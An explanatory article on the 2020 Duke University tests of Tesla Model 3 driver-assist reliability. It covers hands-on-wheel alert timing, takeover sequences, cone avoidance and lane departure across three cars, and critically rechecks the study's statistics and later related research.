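# The Duke University tests of Tesla Model 3 driver assistance by Missy Cummings and Ben Bauchwitz

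## What did the Duke team want to find out, and how did they test it?

Benjamin Bauchwitz and Missy Cummings ran the Duke University tests of the Tesla Model 3 in North Carolina in March 2020. They took three 2018 cars through four tests, about ten times each, to see whether the cars' driver-assist systems (functions that steer, brake or accelerate while a human driver remains responsible) worked the same way every time and in each car. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* (2020), they reported that the systems often did not, with large differences among the cars and among repeated runs of a single car. Some functions hardly varied, chiefly the timing of warnings once a warning sequence had begun. The findings apply only to 2018 cars on the software of early 2020.

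Cummings flew for the US Navy before she became a human-factors engineer, a specialist in how people and machines work together. At the time of the tests she headed Duke's Humans and Autonomy Laboratory, and she is now at George Mason University. Bauchwitz worked with her at Duke and is the first author of the 2020 report.

### Level 2 driving and the attentive driver

Tesla offered the Model 3 with Autopilot, a package that combines automatic steering (Autosteer) with adaptive cruise control, which slows the car behind a slower one. On the driving automation scale from the engineering body SAE International, Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which means it steers and controls speed together but a person has to supervise it constantly. Bauchwitz and Cummings cite an industry estimate that at least 10% of new cars sold in the United States had such systems by 2020.

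When a Level 2 system meets a road it cannot handle, the driver has to take over, and may have had nothing to do for some time. Bauchwitz and Cummings describe three states of attention. Baseline attention wavers a little, as when a driver changes the radio station. Reduced attention stays below that level for a long time. Hypervigilance is a short surge, for example after nearly running off the road, after which attention falls back to the baseline and eventually below it. Supervising a machine that needs little help is boring, which pushes people towards the reduced state. They also cite research in which attention did not necessarily recover once the automation had switched off, so a driver can be in control of the car again while still not fully attentive.

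The handover can also go wrong because drivers know the system's state only from what the car shows them, and they can misread it. Researchers call this error mode confusion. For example, a driver might believe that Autopilot is steering when it has just shut off, or take the name of Tesla's "full self-driving" option literally. Several distracted drivers had already died in crashes with Autopilot engaged, and the 2020 report cites two federal investigations of such crashes.

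For these reasons, Level 2 cars have some form of driver monitoring, a way to judge whether the driver is paying attention. In *Driver Monitoring System Reliability in an Advanced Driving-Assist System Highway Test*, a poster for a North Carolina transport research meeting, Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020) argue that a Level 2 system that works on divided highways needs a way to verify attention, because people use these systems there at the highest speeds and with the greatest risk.

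The 2018 Model 3 monitored the driver's attention through the steering wheel. A sensor measured turning force on the wheel, and the software took enough force as a sign that the driver had deliberately moved it. This measured attention only indirectly, because a driver could pass the check with a hand pulling on the wheel and eyes on a phone, or fail it while watching the road closely with hands in the lap. Some other manufacturers, including Cadillac, used a camera to track the driver's gaze instead.

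### The takeover sequence

The cars showed the same hands-on-wheel alert in two situations. When Autopilot was working normally on an ordinary highway, the alert appeared periodically after the driver had put no force on the wheel for a while. A little force cleared it, and automated driving continued. The alert also appeared when Autopilot could no longer track the lane markings with confidence, and in that case it meant the driver needed to take control.

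If the driver did not respond, the warnings escalated in what the rest of this account calls the takeover sequence:

1. A black bubble appeared on the central touchscreen with an icon and the words "Apply slight turning force to steering wheel."
2. About 10 seconds later the top left of the Autopilot display began to flash blue, more and more intensely, ending in two pairs of beeps.
3. About 5 seconds after that, a large red icon of hands on a wheel replaced the small one, with three pairs of beeps and a message that Autosteer was unavailable for the rest of the drive.

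The hazard lights then came on and the car slowed to a stop. The design allowed 15 seconds between the first alert and the third. The Duke test that triggered the sequence on purpose was run at 35 mph. A car at that speed covers about 770 feet in 15 seconds, so when the first alert appears matters at least as much as how regular the countdown is.

### A gap in the official tests

In 2020 the United States did not regulate how driver monitoring should work or how well it should perform. According to Bauchwitz and Cummings, the new-car ratings of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, covered survival in collisions and rollovers and left out driver-assist functions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested automatic emergency braking and pedestrian detection, but not driver monitoring. Europe's equivalent rating programme had announced that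 it would start assessing driver monitoring in 2022. South Korea's transport ministry was the only major authority that already regulated it.

They objected in particular that none of these bodies' protocols specified how to choose test cars so that the results would hold across differences in trim, configuration or wear. The protocols also relied on laboratory conditions, or assumed that results from one setting would carry over to other weather, light and roads. Testing one car on one fine day shows how the model performs only if cars of that model behave alike and the conditions make no difference. Nobody had established either for systems that depend on cameras and whose software the manufacturer can change remotely through over-the-air updates.

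Bauchwitz and Cummings set out to measure how much repeated runs of one car differed under the same conditions (within-car variation) and how much cars of the same model differed from each other (between-car variation). Where they found variation, they also wanted to know whether light or the sun's position might partly explain it.

They designed four tests around moments at which a car and its driver have to share or exchange control:

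- The highway test measured how regularly the cars put up hands-on-wheel alerts during normal Autopilot driving.
- The lane shift test confronted Autopilot with a mock construction site.
- In the lane departure test, the car drifted out of its lane with only cruise control switched on.
- The curve test took away the lane markings before two sharp bends, to force the takeover sequence.

The team hypothesized that in the lane shift test every car would warn the driver at once and steer around the obstacles, and that in the lane departure test every car would both sound an alert and steer back. For the curve test they predicted significant variation, reasoning that computer vision is probabilistic and its performance can vary widely.

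### Three cars, one driver

Over two weeks in March 2020, the team used a car-sharing service to randomly select three 2018 Model 3s from private owners in the Triangle area of North Carolina. The selection was random only among the cars on offer, a much narrower group than all 2018 Model 3s. Its advantage over borrowing from the manufacturer was that the team got ordinary used cars, in whatever condition and with whatever software their owners had. The three cars ran different software versions, and one had a newer computer and all-wheel drive.

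The team tested each car for one day on a highway and one day on a closed track, in randomised order. The highway was Interstate 540 between Cary and Apex, where the posted limit was 70 mph. The track, a two-mile paved loop 40 feet wide, belonged to the North Carolina Center for Automotive Research (NCCAR) in Garysburg, and the team painted highway-style lane lines on part of it. Each car made ten runs of each test, for a total of 120 runs. The team later excluded two lane departure runs from the analysis because the driver's initial nudge of the wheel had not aimed the car out of its lane.

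The same person drove every run. Before each one, he put the car in park, got out, locked and deactivated it with the key card, and got back in. This gave every run the same starting point. It was also necessary in the curve test because, after a completed takeover sequence, Autosteer stays unavailable until the next drive.

The team matched the cars' settings as far as they could. For example, all three cars had Autosteer and emergency lane departure avoidance on, and forward collision warning set to medium. Because the cars belonged to other people, security restrictions kept the team from changing some settings, and each car ended up in a different acceleration mode. Bauchwitz and Cummings thought this should not have affected any of the tests, but said they could not be certain because they could not examine the cars' internal logic.

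All runs took place between noon and 5 p.m. Cummings and Bauchwitz call the conditions similar, which is true of the factors most likely to affect a camera: it did not rain on any of the six test days, and visibility was always 10 miles. Temperatures ranged from 59 to 84 degrees Fahrenheit, and skies from fair to cloudy. The results therefore cover only dry spring afternoons, not night or rain, where the paper's argument about weather and light suggests problems would be likely.

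Three synchronised cameras recorded each run, one facing the road, one the driver and one the car's touchscreen. Team members then reviewed the video by hand and marked the first frame in which each event appeared. At 25 frames a second, this timed each alert to within 0.04 seconds, an error too small to matter to a driver. For the three track tests, they also estimated brightness from the strip of sky at the top of the road camera's picture.

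The driver only simulated distraction. In the highway test he watched the screen continuously so that he could respond to each alert as fast as possible, and otherwise kept his hands off the wheel unless safety required him to step in. In the lane shift test he steered away if a collision was imminent, and in the curve test he deliberately ignored every warning. This was a sensible way to isolate the car's behaviour, since using a truly distracted driver would have been dangerous and added variation to the results. But the tests therefore provide no evidence of how fast a distracted person notices a message or how well that person then drives. When Bauchwitz and Cummings class a run as unsafe, they judge that the car's behaviour, or its lack of warning, would probably have led to harm with an inattentive driver.

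### Tesla's design figures

Three cars can behave the same way and all be wrong, so the team also needed an outside standard. Bauchwitz and Cummings took Tesla's design figures from findings published in February 2020 by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents. The findings concerned a March 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, in which a Tesla sport utility vehicle on Autopilot hit a crash attenuator, a barrier that absorbs impact.

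The figures cover both kinds of warning. For the takeover sequence they give the 10 and 5 seconds described above. For highway driving they give the longest time that the car should run without force on the wheel before an alert, which falls in a straight line from 60 seconds at 25 mph to 10 seconds at 90 mph. At a speed of *v* miles per hour the permitted interval in seconds is

60 − (50/65) × (*v* − 25),

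which comes to about 25.4 seconds at 70 mph. Put differently, the interval should lengthen by one second for every 1.3 mph that the car slows down. Bauchwitz and Cummings also attribute to Tesla a limit of 400 milliseconds between the disappearance of lane markings and the first takeover alert, though without giving a reference for that number.

The Duke team got these design figures second-hand, from the NTSB's investigation of a different Tesla model that crashed two years before the tests. Tesla could have set different values for the Model 3 or changed them in an update. If a Duke measurement differs from the design figure, the car may have missed its specification, or its specification may have differed from the one in the NTSB document. This uncertainty does not affect the comparisons among the three cars.

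### Where the results appeared

The Collaborative Sciences Center for Road Safety (CSCRS), a university centre sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, funded the tests. Its report of 1 October 2020 gives the full account of all four. CSCRS's page for the wider project, *Safety testing for connected and automated vehicles*, lists this as an interim report, alongside videos of the runs. The project aimed to develop a standard procedure for testing cars with Level 2 and Level 3 automation. A University of Tennessee engineer led it, and Cummings was one of two co-investigators.

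Two journal papers followed in 2022. One, in *Transportation Research Record*, covered the curve test. *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment* (Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang, 2022) cites it as *Individual Differences Dominate Variation in ADAS Takeover Alert Behavior*. The other, in the August issue of *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems*, covered the remaining three tests. Cummings and colleagues list it as *Safety Implications of Variability in Autonomous Driving Assist Performance*, but Dan D., in an owners' forum post called *Missy Cummings investigates Tesla (Aug 2022 IEEE)*, gives the last word of the title as *Alerting*.

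*ADAS Vision Risk Assessment*, dated December 2022, is a follow-up study. It again used three cars per model and many repeated runs, but it tested two unnamed 2021 models and examined the effects of sun glare and worn lane markings. In *Driver Alerting in ADAS-Equipped Cars*, presented at an IEEE conference, Cummings and Bauchwitz (2023) compared two models on the highway and again reported inconsistencies across cars of the same model.

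## What did the cars do in the four tests?

Cars 1 and 3 behaved much alike. Car 2 swerved on the highway and drove at the cones in every run of the lane shift test, which the other two never did. The table lists the main outcomes for each car.

| Test and measure | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: alert cycles | 62 | 23 | 64 |
| Highway: cycles ending in unsafe driving | 0 | 7 | 0 |
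| Highway: cycles ending with Autopilot shutting off | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Highway: mean hands-off interval (seconds) | 32.3 | 30.2 | 33.0 |
| Curve: runs ending in a safe stop | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Curve: first alert early / middle / late | 0 / 9 / 1 | 5 / 0 / 5 | 0 / 6 / 4 |
| Lane shift: runs avoiding all cones | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Lane shift: runs with an alarm | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
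| Lane departure: runs with neither alarm nor steering | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 8 |

### The highway test

The team drove each car five times in each direction along a 5.2-mile stretch of Interstate 540. The driver switched on Autopilot at 70 mph in the third lane from the left, where the car would not need to change lanes, and took his hands off the wheel. When the hands-on-wheel alert appeared, he wiggled the wheel about 5 degrees each way until the message cleared, then let go again. The team counted each round of hands-off driving, alert and response as one cycle. An uninterrupted run took about four and a half minutes and contained seven or eight cycles.

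At 70 mph, Tesla's straight-line design rule permits 25.4 seconds of hands-off driving before an alert. All three cars usually took longer to alert the driver. The mean intervals were 32.3, 30.2 and 33.0 seconds, and the medians were all between 31 and 32. The shortest interval on Cars 1 and 3 was 30.9 seconds. A car at that speed travels about half a mile in 25.4 seconds, and the extra six seconds or so add roughly 650 feet.

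Whether this was a fault depends on which rule the cars were following. The rule described here comes from *Tesla crash* (Wagman, 2020), a trade-press account of the federal investigation. Wagman reported that Tesla introduced it in a 2018 software update, after the Mountain View crash, and gave only the end points, at 25 and 90 mph, as examples. If the interval drops in steps between those speeds, or if Tesla had changed the rule by 2020, the company may have intended an interval of about 32 seconds at 70 mph.

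The cars adjusted the interval to their speed. When slower traffic held them back, the interval grew to as much as 43.4 seconds on Car 1 and 43.8 seconds on Car 3. In Bauchwitz and Cummings's regression table, each drop of one mile per hour added 0.92 seconds, compared with 0.77 in the design rule. After accounting for speed, they still found a statistically significant difference of less than two seconds between Cars 2 and 3.

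The intervals between alerts had standard deviations of 2.0 seconds in Tesla Car 1 and 3.3 seconds in Tesla Car 3. In the summer of 2021, Cummings and colleagues ran a similar hands-off test on two other models for a follow-up study, at 70 mph on another part of I-540. One model showed an alert about every 34 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and the Teslas were much closer to this model than to the other. The other model averaged 52 seconds between alerts, but its intervals ranged from 16 to 130 seconds, and in eight runs no alert appeared.

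On every car, the alert disappeared a median of about 0.6 seconds after the driver first touched the wheel. The longest time was 10.4 seconds, on Car 3. Bauchwitz and Cummings measured this because concentrating on clearing an alert distracts the driver.

The larger differences were in how the cycles ended. In 137 of the 149 cycles, the alert cleared and Autopilot stayed on, as it should. In five, Autopilot shut off with two chimes and left the driver in control, even though he had responded correctly. Bauchwitz and Cummings counted these shutoffs as unsafe because a distracted driver might not notice that the car had stopped steering. On Cars 1 and 3, shutoffs were the only problem and happened four times in 126 cycles.

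Bauchwitz and Cummings wrote that Car 2 "vigorously pinballed" from side to side within its lane almost as soon as the driver switched on Autopilot, and it routinely hit the rumble strips. Seven of its 23 cycles, or 30%, ended in this kind of unsafe driving. The driver left Autopilot off for the rest of a run after any takeover, so the seven failures appear to have happened in seven of Car 2's 10 runs. Another run ended in a shutoff, so Autopilot could have completed at most two. Two full runs would produce about 15 successful cycles, which is Car 2's total, so Autopilot can only have lasted a short time in most of the other runs.

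The number of recorded intervals implies that in six of the seven failures the car had not yet shown an alert in that cycle, so the driver had to notice the swerving himself. Once, Car 2 alerted the driver to put his hands on the wheel after only 11 seconds at 70 mph.

Problems also occurred outside the measured runs. The driver struggled to use Autopilot consistently on the way to the test track, and Car 2 gave abrupt lane departure alarms several times, both when Autopilot was steering and when he was. Its driving seemed to improve slightly over the course of the highway runs.

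### The curve test

On the track, the team wanted to make Autopilot lose its lane and measure how long it took to alert the driver. Each run began on a straight section with painted highway-style lines. The driver brought the car to 35 mph, set the cruise control, and switched on Autopilot after passing the fourth lane marking. The lines then ended, and the track went through two sharp bends of about 120 and 190 degrees. The driver did not respond to anything the car displayed.

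All 30 runs ended in a safe stop. Autopilot kept the car on the track through both bends without lane lines or human help, and then stopped it. Car 2, which could hardly stay in its lane on the highway, did this in all ten of its runs.

The timing of the takeover sequence also matched its design almost exactly. On average, the second alert came 9.98 to 10.00 seconds after the first, depending on the car, and the third normally came 5 seconds after that. In one run, Car 2 skipped the second alert and went from the first to the last in 9.84 seconds, so the driver had about a third less warning time. In the other 29 runs, the sequence took 14.9 to 15.2 seconds.

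The point at which the sequence began varied far more. At 35 mph, a car travels about 20 feet in the 400 milliseconds that Tesla's reported specification allows before the first alert. The earliest alert in any run came 43 feet into the curve, after about 0.8 seconds, and most came much later. They fell into three groups:

- **Early:** 5 runs, centred about 121 feet into the curve, or 2.4 seconds after entering it. All five were Car 2's.
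- **Middle:** 15 runs, centred about 673 feet into the curve, or 13 seconds. Nine were Car 1's and six Car 3's. (The text of the 2020 report gives the centre as 637 feet, while its table has 673.)
- **Late:** 10 runs, centred about 1,248 feet into the curve, or 24 seconds. One was Car 1's, five were Car 2's and four Car 3's.

The team used a clustering analysis, which sorts measurements into groups of neighbouring values, and found that three groups fit best. They had not chosen that number in advance. The late group was especially tight, with all ten alerts between 1,240 and 1,255 feet. Alerts from three cars are unlikely to have fallen that close together by chance, so something about that part of the track probably triggered them.

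Half of Car 2's first alerts came within the first 172 feet and half after more than 1,200. Its average of 686 feet is close to Car 1's 737 but misleading, because none of its first alerts came near that distance. The 15-second countdown starts only with the first alert, so the final warning came about 17 seconds into the curve in a typical run with an early alert and about 39 seconds in one with a late alert. A driver who knew the car only from runs with early alerts would have had no reason to expect the late ones.

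Wagman reported that in the Mountain View crash, the car lost track of the lane lines about five seconds before it hit the barrier. An alert delayed as long as those in Car 2's early group would have left that driver less than three seconds to react, and one delayed as long as those in the middle group would have come too late.

The cars may not have broken a specification. Wagman reported that the 2018 update brought faster warnings when the car detected neither hands on the wheel nor a valid lane line, but gave no figure in milliseconds. The Duke cars also kept to the track after the paint ran out, so the software must have been following something else, perhaps the edges of the pavement. If it treated those edges as a lane, the 400 milliseconds may not have started when the paint ended. That would explain a late alert, but it would not make the alert more useful to a driver who believed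 the car was still reading lane markings.

### The lane shift test

The mock construction site occupied the same 330-foot straight. The driver steered the car through the approach at 25 mph, lined it up in the right-hand lane, and switched on Autopilot at the start of the straight. After 200 feet, a solid yellow line directed traffic from the right-hand lane into the centre one. The old dashed white lines were still visible, as they often are at real roadworks. Over the last 40 feet, a slanting row of seven traffic cones closed the right-hand lane. At 25 mph, a car had about two and a half seconds between the start of the yellow line and the first cones.

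Although Tesla did not design Autopilot for construction sites, Cars 1 and 3 avoided all the cones in all 20 of their runs. Car 2 did not steer away in any of its 10 runs, and the driver had to step in when a collision was imminent. This was the sharpest difference between the cars in the study. A tester with only one car would have concluded that the Model 3 handled this layout either every time or never, depending on the car.

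The alarms were far less predictable than the steering. They sounded in 6 of Car 1's runs, 3 of Car 2's and 7 of Car 3's, so 14 of the 30 runs had no alarm. Cars 1 and 3 steered clear of the cones even when no alarm sounded, but Car 2 headed for the cones without an alarm in seven of its ten runs.

When an alarm did sound, it came late. Bauchwitz and Cummings worked out each car's position at that moment from the number of cones still visible to its forward camera. Each car gave the alarm at a consistent point, with Car 3 about 10 feet further on than the others. On average, between 5.7 and 6.6 of the seven cones were in view, so the car had nearly reached the barricade or was already passing the first cones. None of the cars gave the immediate warning that the team had predicted. A distracted driver in Car 2 would have had about a second at most to look up, understand the scene and steer.

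Bauchwitz and Cummings could not tell whether Cars 1 and 3 were responding to the cones or simply following the yellow line. This matters because a car that follows paint would be no safer at roadworks marked only with cones. The researchers took an alarm as a sign that the car had detected the obstacles. Cummings and colleagues later wrote that in many runs the car detected and labelled a cone but did nothing to avoid it, and that in many others it did not recognise the cone at all. Since Car 2 was the only one to fail, the runs with detection but no avoidance must have been Car 2's.

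According to Wagman, the same 2018 update also added a function that sounds a chime and brakes hard when certain unknown objects block the road ahead, with up to 2.5 seconds' warning. At 25 mph, that is about 90 feet. If the Model 3 had this function, and if it covered traffic cones, Car 2 should have given an alarm well before the barricade in every run. The published results record alarms and steering but not braking, so they don't show whether the car had begun to slow before the driver took over.

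### The lane departure test

The last test used much less automation. The driver took the car to 35 mph and switched on only adaptive cruise control, so he still had to steer. At a marked point he turned the wheel about 4 degrees, aiming the car just to the left of a cone 130 feet ahead at the right-hand edge of the track. He then stopped steering, like a driver drifting while looking at a phone. Emergency lane departure avoidance was on, so each car should have sounded an alarm and steered back.

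In 14 of the 28 valid runs, the car neither gave an alarm nor corrected its course. It gave an alarm without steering in about eight runs and corrected its course in about six, or roughly one in five, although the driver had every reason to think the function was active. (The text and a table in the 2020 report differ by one run on how to divide the last two groups.)

Bauchwitz and Cummings concluded that half of the runs would probably have ended in a crash if the driver had really been distracted. This assumes that he would not have looked up in time on his own, which is reasonable because at 35 mph the car needed only about two and a half seconds to reach the cone at the edge. The runs with an alarm but no steering are harder to judge because their outcome would have depended on how quickly the driver reacted, which the test did not measure.

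Car 1 did nothing in 3 of its 10 runs, Car 2 in 6 of 10 and Car 3 in 5 of 8. With so few runs, those differences could easily be chance, and the team's statistical test found them not significant. The variation within each car is harder to dismiss, because every car responded to the drift in some runs and ignored it in others, although the driver was trying to repeat the same manoeuvre. His nudges varied from less than 1 degree to almost 8, but their size had no detectable relation to the outcome.

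### What was regular and what was not

The most consistent measurements across the tests were those a timer could control, which were the gap between hands-on-wheel alerts and the countdown in the takeover sequence. Most of the inconsistent ones required the car to interpret the road and judge whether it had lost its lane, whether something blocked the way, or whether it was about to leave the track. Some results that depended on interpreting the road were consistent, however. Cars 1 and 3 steered around the cones successfully every time, and all three cars handled the bends safely.

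Even Cars 1 and 3 differed in how soon they involved the driver. Car 3 tended to go further into the curves before its first alert, gave its alarm later at the construction site, and was less likely to respond when it drifted out of its lane. Bauchwitz and Cummings call Car 3 the less "cautious" of the two.

Cummings and Bauchwitz also thought it ironic that the cars did best in what looked like the hardest test, staying on the track through extreme bends while the driver ignored every warning, and worse at detecting a gradual drift or a row of cones. They suggest that the software may detect sharp bends more easily than a road edge that the car approaches slowly, or that Tesla's engineers worked more on the problems that seemed difficult. Either could be true, but the tests did not compare how one function handled easier and harder versions of the same task. Autopilot was steering in the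 bends, while in the lane departure test it was off and the car depended on a separate emergency function. The good result in the bends also applies to control of the car, not to warning the driver. In ten of those 30 runs, a car travelled nearly a quarter of a mile without lane markings before it requested the driver's help.

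## What explains the variation, and how much can three cars show?

Car 2 differed from the other cars in so many ways that its poor results cannot be attributed to any one of them. Besides having a newer computer and all-wheel drive, it was the only one running software version 2020.12. The team also drove it in "sport" acceleration mode, while Car 1 allowed only "chill" and Car 3 used "standard". Each of these is a confound, another difference between the cars that could explain the results equally well.

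The software is an obvious possible cause, because Car 2 had received its update the evening before testing began. But its owner, who had not yet used Autopilot on the new version, told the team that he had seen similar trouble on earlier ones. If he was right, the latest update cannot be the whole cause. He said the trouble came in the first hour or two after fast charging and then gradually faded. The team had fast-charged the car immediately before the highway runs and about an hour before the track runs. Bauchwitz and Cummings think the charging may explain some of the odd behaviour, but they offer no mechanism, and they did not test the car without charging it first.

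A badly calibrated camera might also explain the variation. Cummings and colleagues raised this possibility for inconsistent cars in their follow-up study. It could explain why Car 2 gave lane departure alarms while the driver was steering, but it less easily explains the car's ten safe runs through the bends.

Bauchwitz and Cummings also suggest that over-the-air updates may introduce hidden faults. To check that, the team would have needed to run the same test on one car before and after an update. Car 1's software version did change between its highway and track days, but the team ran different tests on those days.

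### Cars 1 and 3

Cars 1 and 3 are better to compare because they were more alike. Both had the standard computer and two-wheel drive, and both ran software version 2020.4.1 on the track. (An appendix table assigns the versions differently, but it also contradicts itself by listing a day labelled "Highway 2" as a track day.) The two cars still had different acceleration modes, and the team tested them on different days.

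Some of the differences between the cars are too small to distinguish from chance. In the curve test, Car 1 had nine middle alerts and one late one, while Car 3 had six middle alerts and four late ones. If the cars were identical, a split at least that uneven would occur about 30% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. In the lane departure test, one car failed to respond in 3 of 10 runs and another in 5 of 8, and the same calculation gives about 34%.

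The cars differed more clearly in where they gave the alarm at the construction site. Car 1 always gave its alarm with at least 6.3 cones in view and Car 3 with at most 5.8, so their ranges did not overlap. But the gap was only about 10 feet, which a car covers in about a quarter of a second at 25 mph.

On the highway, the two cars ran different software but behaved almost identically. After accounting for speed, their average intervals between hands-on-wheel alerts differed by 0.07 seconds.

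### Repeated runs of one car

Differences between runs of a single car are the hardest to attribute to the confounds above. During a day on the track, the car's computer, software and settings stayed the same, as did the driver and the road. The confounds therefore can't explain why Car 2's first alert in the curves came either very early or very late, or why every car responded to some lane departures but not others.

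Smaller things did vary, such as the car's exact position in the lane, the driver's nudge of the wheel, the time since charging and the light. Software that follows fixed rules can still respond differently when its inputs differ slightly. A driver cannot see or control such details, so the result is unpredictable to the driver whether it comes from these small differences or from randomness in the software. The distinction matters to engineers because they can look for a hidden trigger and fix it.

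### Brightness and the sun

Bauchwitz and Cummings examined whether lighting was one such trigger. They measured brightness as luma, on a scale from 0 to 255, and calculated the sun's compass direction from the date and time.

In two of the three track tests, the team found no link between brightness and the cars' behaviour. Brightness did not differ detectably between lane shift runs with and without an alarm (p = 0.43), or among the lane departure outcomes (p = 0.96). The p value is the probability of a difference at least that large if none existed, and the team treated values below 0.05 as significant. Brightness differed strongly from car to car, but the team track-tested each car on a different day, with recorded start times of 1 p.m. for two cars and 4 p.m. for the third.

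The curve test gave weak evidence that brightness and the sun's direction may have affected whether alerts came early. Brightness over the 150 feet before the stretch where the early alerts occurred averaged 178 in the runs with early alerts and 163 in the rest. The sun's direction averaged 189 degrees in the runs with early alerts and 212 degrees in the others. The p values were 0.06 for brightness and 0.08 for the sun's direction, so neither met the team's own threshold for statistical significance.

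A lower p value would not have established an effect of light, because all five early alerts came from Car 2. The team also fitted a logistic regression, a model that estimates the odds of an outcome, and reported that it classified 85% of runs correctly. That figure is consistent with 17 correct out of the 20 runs with early or middle alerts, whereas guessing "middle" every time would have been correct for 15. All the middle alerts came from Cars 1 and 3, so a model of those 20 runs cannot separate the effect of light from differences between Car 2 and the other cars. Comparing Car 2's five early runs with its five late ones would have avoided this problem, but the 2020 report does not include that comparison.

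The size of the claimed effect is also wrong. Bauchwitz and Cummings say that each extra unit of luma made an early alert 12% more likely. Their coefficient of −0.176 means the odds fell by 16% per unit, or rose by 19% if they had coded the outcomes the other way round.

Cummings and Bauchwitz acknowledge that their light measurements were also weak. Their camera adjusted its own exposure, which kept the touchscreen legible but hid some of the variation in light. They call for further work with light meters.

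### Errors in the published statistics

The team compared the cars' results with chi-squared tests, which measure how far the counts differ from those expected if all the cars behaved alike. Several published values do not match the counts.

| Comparison of the three cars | Published chi-squared | Recalculated from printed counts | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane shift: cones avoided or not | 130.0 | 30.0 | Yes, with either value |
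| Highway: how cycles ended | 52.7 | 41.5 | Yes, with either value |
| Curve: early, middle or late alert | 22.4 | 21.0 | Yes, with either value |
| Lane shift: alarm or no alarm | 3.5 | 3.5 | No |
| Lane departure: outcome | 3.4 | 3.8 | No, with either value |

The lane shift value of 130 is impossible because, with two outcomes, the statistic cannot exceed the number of runs, which was 30. The correct value is 30, the maximum, because Car 2 failed every time and the other two cars never did.

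According to the text, 30% of runs in the curve test had the latest alerts, but the table shows 10 of 30, or a third. Both the 30% and the published 22.4 would be right if Car 2 had six early alerts and four late ones. But Car 2's average distance of 686 feet fits only an even split, so the table is probably correct.

An appendix table lists three lane-departure runs in which Car 1 only gave an alarm and four in which it also steered. Swapping those two numbers reproduces both the percentages in the text and the published chi-squared value. It also undermines a minor claim, that Car 3 was less likely than Car 1 to add steering when it gave an alarm. With the numbers swapped, Car 3 steered after two of its three alarms and Car 1 after three of its seven, though three alarms are too few to rank the cars either way.

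A more serious problem than the arithmetic is that the highway analysis treats 149 alert cycles as independent observations, although they came from 30 runs of three cars. Whatever made Car 2 swerve in one cycle was probably still present in the next. Counting whole runs is safer. Car 2 drove unsafely in seven of its ten runs and the other two cars in none of their 20, a split that chance would produce about once in 17,000 times. So Car 2 did behave differently on its highway day, but this result doesn't show how many other Model 3s would behave like it.

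### What a sample of three allows

Bauchwitz and Cummings acknowledge that with so few cars they cannot easily separate differences between individual cars from differences in software. They argue that the variation is noteworthy whatever its cause, because certification does not account for it. This is a good argument against testing only one Model 3, since buyers and regulators would encounter the same mixture of computers and software versions on the road.

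The study doesn't show how common the problem was. Even if the three cars had been a random sample of all 2018 Model 3s, one bad car in three would give a 95% confidence interval of under 1% to about 91% for the share that behaved like Car 2. Dan D. complained on the owners' forum that the cars were "slightly different" and the driving tests thin. The differences between the cars are a fair objection to blaming the model as a whole, but they matter much less for the variation within each car.

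### Simulated distraction and unusual roads

The driver in the Duke tests only pretended to be distracted, so real drivers might have fared better. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT analysed a month of ordinary driving in 2020 Model 3s by each of 14 people new to partial automation. Autopilot gave them 3,858 reminders, and 98% of these ended at the first stage.

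In the later study, drivers whose hands were off the wheel took 2.6 seconds on average to put one back. The Duke driver, who was watching the screen, took between 0.9 and 1.3 seconds on average, depending on the car. The alarms at the mock construction site left about a second at most, so a driver who took 2.6 seconds would not have reached the wheel in time. However, drivers might respond faster to a loud alarm than to a silent icon.

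Other results suggest that the simulated driver was worse than typical. In 52% of the first-stage alerts with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel, and drivers looked at the road for an estimated 77% of the time just before these alerts. But between the first week and the fourth, the share of time with no hands on the wheel around first-stage alerts rose by 33 percentage points. First-stage alerts per mile rose by 26%, while escalated ones fell by 64%. Mueller and colleagues conclude that people learned how long they could do other things before the warnings became serious. Drivers can learn this from a regular countdown, and an irregular first alert, like those in the Duke curve test, is then more dangerous to them.

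The sample was small and included only two women, and about a third of the first-stage alerts lacked usable data on where the driver was looking. But research on other systems has produced similar results. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, a four-week trial of Pilot Assist, two of the three groups had higher odds of distraction or hands-free driving in the later weeks. The UK government's evidence review, *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, associates Level 2 systems with lower attention than manual driving. After two crashes, the NTSB found that Ford's driver monitoring did not effectively curb visual distraction.

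Car 2 may have been working as Tesla intended when it skipped an alert. In the IIHS and MIT study, three of the 72 escalated sequences also jumped from the first stage straight to the last, and Mueller and colleagues treat such jumps as part of a design that adapts to the driver and the road. The first stage of those sequences usually lasted about 13 seconds and could last 15, compared with 10 in the Duke tests. The software dated from 2021 and 2022, so Tesla may have changed the countdown within two years.

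Critics can also object that some of the tests were unfair to Autopilot. The construction site lay outside its intended use, and few highways have unmarked bends of 190 degrees. Failing to steer around the cones is therefore weak evidence of a defect. The lack of a warning is more serious, since drivers encounter roadworks with Autopilot on, and the cars let them use it there. The objection does not apply to the highway test, because Car 2 swerved on an ordinary interstate in dry weather.

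### The 2021 follow-up

In their follow-up study, Cummings and colleagues called the two models A and B. Each of the six cars made 40 highway runs, for a total of 240. Half the runs took place with the sun more than 40 degrees above the horizon, and half with it between 4 and 20 degrees. This time the team locked the cameras' exposure and mounted a light sensor outside the car.

Cummings and Bauchwitz concluded that Model B adapted to glare by alerting the driver more often when the sun was low, though in their 2023 conference paper they wrote more cautiously that one model "appears to increase alerting". The evidence for either claim is poor. When the sun was low, it was in view at a larger share of Model B's alerts, with a chi-squared value of 40.7. But a low sun tends to be in view more of the time, so it would coincide with more alerts even if the car issued alerts on a simple timer.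 Model B's average interval between alerts was nearly the same with a low sun (34.3 seconds) as with a high one (34.6 seconds).

The Model A cars differed more from one another. Car A1 averaged about 65 seconds between alerts and Car A2 about 46. Almost all alerts in both models were silent, and only Model B added a chime, seven times in all.

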